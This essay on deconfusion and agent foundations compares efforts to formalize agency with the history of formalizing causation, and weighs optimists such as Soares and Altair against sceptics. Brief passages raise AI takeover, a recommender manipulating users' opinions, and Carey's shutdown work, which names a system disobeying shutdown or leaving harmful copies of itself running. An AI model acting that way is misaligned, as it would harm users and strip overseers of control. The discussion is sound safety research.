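Soares's example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity equals infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by such problems. Students today can avoid the mistake without being as clever as Georg Cantor, because they can learn the ideas he and others worked out.

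Soares thinks researchers are still confused about AI in this way. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reasons about a board and not about the world. Intuitively, that is one reason not to worry that it will take over the world, however powerful its computer is. But Soares can't say exactly what "reasoning about the world" means, since ancient humans did it without knowing that physical equations existed. Companies might build very powerful AI without resolving this confusion, just as evolution produced human brains without understanding them. People now use birth control, which defeats the "purpose" for which evolution selected them.

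Causation is a good example of deconfusion. A student who has learned the back-door criterion can now explain why Lindley and Novick's two examples need different tables, even if the student is a much worse statistician than Lindley or Novick.

People in agent foundations, the field that tries to understand agents mathematically, still use the term. The mission of Dovetail, one group in the field, is to make powerful AI safer through "foundational mathematics research", as quoted in *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*. *Deconfusion* describes a more specific goal, which is to define certain mathematical objects and prove that they have certain properties. Researchers have strong intuitions that this should be possible, but the work "hasn't succeeded yet" because they are still too confused.

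Outsiders can't easily tell whether this kind of research is making progress. Soares conceded in 2018 that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments rather than concrete demonstrations. The work on causation, by contrast, produced numbers that a trial could have shown to be wrong. Wright had a number for the guinea pigs' growth within months of publishing his method, and Pearl's formula gives a success rate for each kidney operation.

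### The sceptics were wrong before

The best argument for optimism about formalizing agency is that able people were wrongly confident that science could not use causation or did not need it. Russell called the law of causality a relic, and Pearson called cause and effect a fetish. Within a century, researchers had exact rules for calculating the effects of interventions.

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* makes a broader version of this argument. Early scientists found a few systems simple enough to predict, such as the planets and objects on very smooth slopes, and expanded their knowledge from there. The world turned out to be more knowable than it had seemed. People who doubt that anyone can predict the behaviour of advanced AI may likewise be underestimating how much can be known. For causation, the randomized experiment served as the smooth slope, because random assignment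 removes most of the complications.

The history shows that scepticism from experts is weak evidence. Lindley and Novick complained that causation wasn't well defined, but the problem turned out to be their notation. Similarly, the lack of a good definition of agency today tells us little about whether one is possible. Some of the sceptics' points still stand, though. Russell denied that causes belong in fundamental physics, and philosophers still argue about it. Niles was right that Wright needed to explain when a small diagram is good enough. In online discussions about formalizing vague concepts, one person has compared the remaining problems with causal theory to the problems in Newton's theory that general relativity fixed. The comparison seems fair for interventions, but it is too generous for actual causation, where the definitions keep changing and researchers aren't sure they are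 all defining the same thing.

Optimists can also point out that Pearl originally developed his graphs to combine evidence quickly in expert systems, and that few people in 1982 would have expected research on faster calculation to explain causation. So it may be a mistake to dismiss abstract work on agents because nobody can say how it will be useful. But Bayesian networks were already useful for combining evidence before anyone had worked out how to use them for interventions. Their history is a better argument for funding a wide range of research than for expecting any particular theory of agency to succeed.

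### How to choose a precedent

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing was trying to understand something real, but he probably didn't need experiments to write his 1936 paper. People also designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them.

An anonymous commenter on Altair's essay objected that people remember such successes and forget the failures. Most pure mathematics never has a practical use, and computation may be unusually easy to formalize. This is a serious problem for arguments from history, because a list of ten vague ideas that somebody made precise doesn't show whether people tried with twenty ideas or a thousand. Soares's precedents, which include calculus and electromagnetism, are all successes. So is chaos theory, which Altair and a colleague, Elizabeth, have considered studying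 to learn how a new field finds its methods.

Causation has the same problem, since people cite it as a precedent only because its formalization partly worked. Counting the failed attempts helps, but they were still attempts at a concept that somebody eventually formalized. A fairer test would be to list the concepts that scientists considered important but vague in 1920 and count how many now have exact and useful definitions. Probability and computation would do well, but biologists still disagree about how to define "life" and "species".

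Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments end up forgotten too, and that base rates leave out how valuable the rare successes were. Their value is a good reason to try even if success is unlikely, but it doesn't make success more likely. The anonymous critic answered that the successful theories survived because experiments exposed the mistakes in early versions. The history of causation partly supports this. LaLonde needed an experiment to show how badly adjustment can go wrong, but Neyman's potential yields and Pearl's d-separation came from thinking, not experiments.

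### Could anything contradict a theory of agency?

The sceptic's strongest point is that randomized experiments could check claims about causation, while claims about agency may have no comparable test. Altair says it is hard to think of a relevant experiment, because the powerful agents in question don't exist, building them just to test them would be too dangerous, and existing AI models don't behave in the way Altair wants to understand. Altair believes that what people already know determines the answers, just as axioms determine whether a mathematical conjecture is true.

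AI agents have become much more capable since Altair wrote this in August 2025, so the point about existing models is now weaker. The anonymous commenter also thought that a theory of agency should at least have implications for humans, who are agents some of the time.

A concept can be formalized without experiments if very different definitions of it turn out to agree, as happened with computation. The definitions of agency so far disagree. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, while MacDermott and colleagues' measure can give the same rock the highest possible score. The measure has a somewhat different purpose, but nobody has an independent way to find out which answer is right.

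Some claims about agents are easy to check. If a graph implies that a recommender has no incentive to change its users' opinions, researchers can train one in a simulation and see whether it changes them anyway. No similar test can settle whether the recommender is "really" an agent. If agency is formalized the way causation was, researchers will probably agree about how a system responds to changes in its environment long before they agree about what its goals are, if they ever do.

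### Starting from the problem

Carey recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and work backwards to the concepts they need, instead of developing incentive concepts and then looking for uses. For example, if we want AI systems to explain their decisions, response incentives could help identify which observations would influence an ideal agent's decision. But we would also need to know how strong each influence is, and whether the system can explain itself at all, which has little to do with incentives.

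Carey's own work on shutdown is an example of this approach. It identifies three conditions that together guarantee that a person with an off switch comes to no harm. The system has to obey the instruction to shut down, the person has to be vigilant enough to give it when necessary, and the system has to be cautious, so that it doesn't, for instance, leave harmful copies of itself running. The work also exposed a weakness in the graphical tests, because a graph has the same arrow from the instruction to the system's behaviour whether the system always obeys or always does the opposite.

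Much of the history of formalizing causation supports Carey's advice. Wright wanted to explain the coats of guinea pigs, Neyman wanted to compare crops, and Haavelmo wanted to predict the effects of government spending. Each produced something that later theories kept. By contrast, work on actual causation has mostly started from hypothetical cases, such as ones about rock-throwers and assassins, and has produced a long series of definitions and counterexamples.

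Starting from a problem isn't enough, though. Granger had a practical problem too, and still ended up with a poor definition of causation. A theory can also end up solving a different problem from the one its inventor started with. If Pearl had worked backwards from the question of which kidney operation is better, he might never have invented Bayesian networks. Once a tool exists, improving it for its own sake can be useful. Because of the 2006 completeness proofs, later researchers could tell when to stop looking for a formula and collect more data, even though nobody had needed the proofs to analyse a particular drug.

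For agency, this suggests following Carey's advice when deciding what to define, because a concrete problem also makes it possible to find out that the definition is wrong. This is a weaker reason to stop abstract work that has no application yet, because researchers could still name a system, such as a simulated recommender or a simple robot, and say in advance what their theory implies about it.
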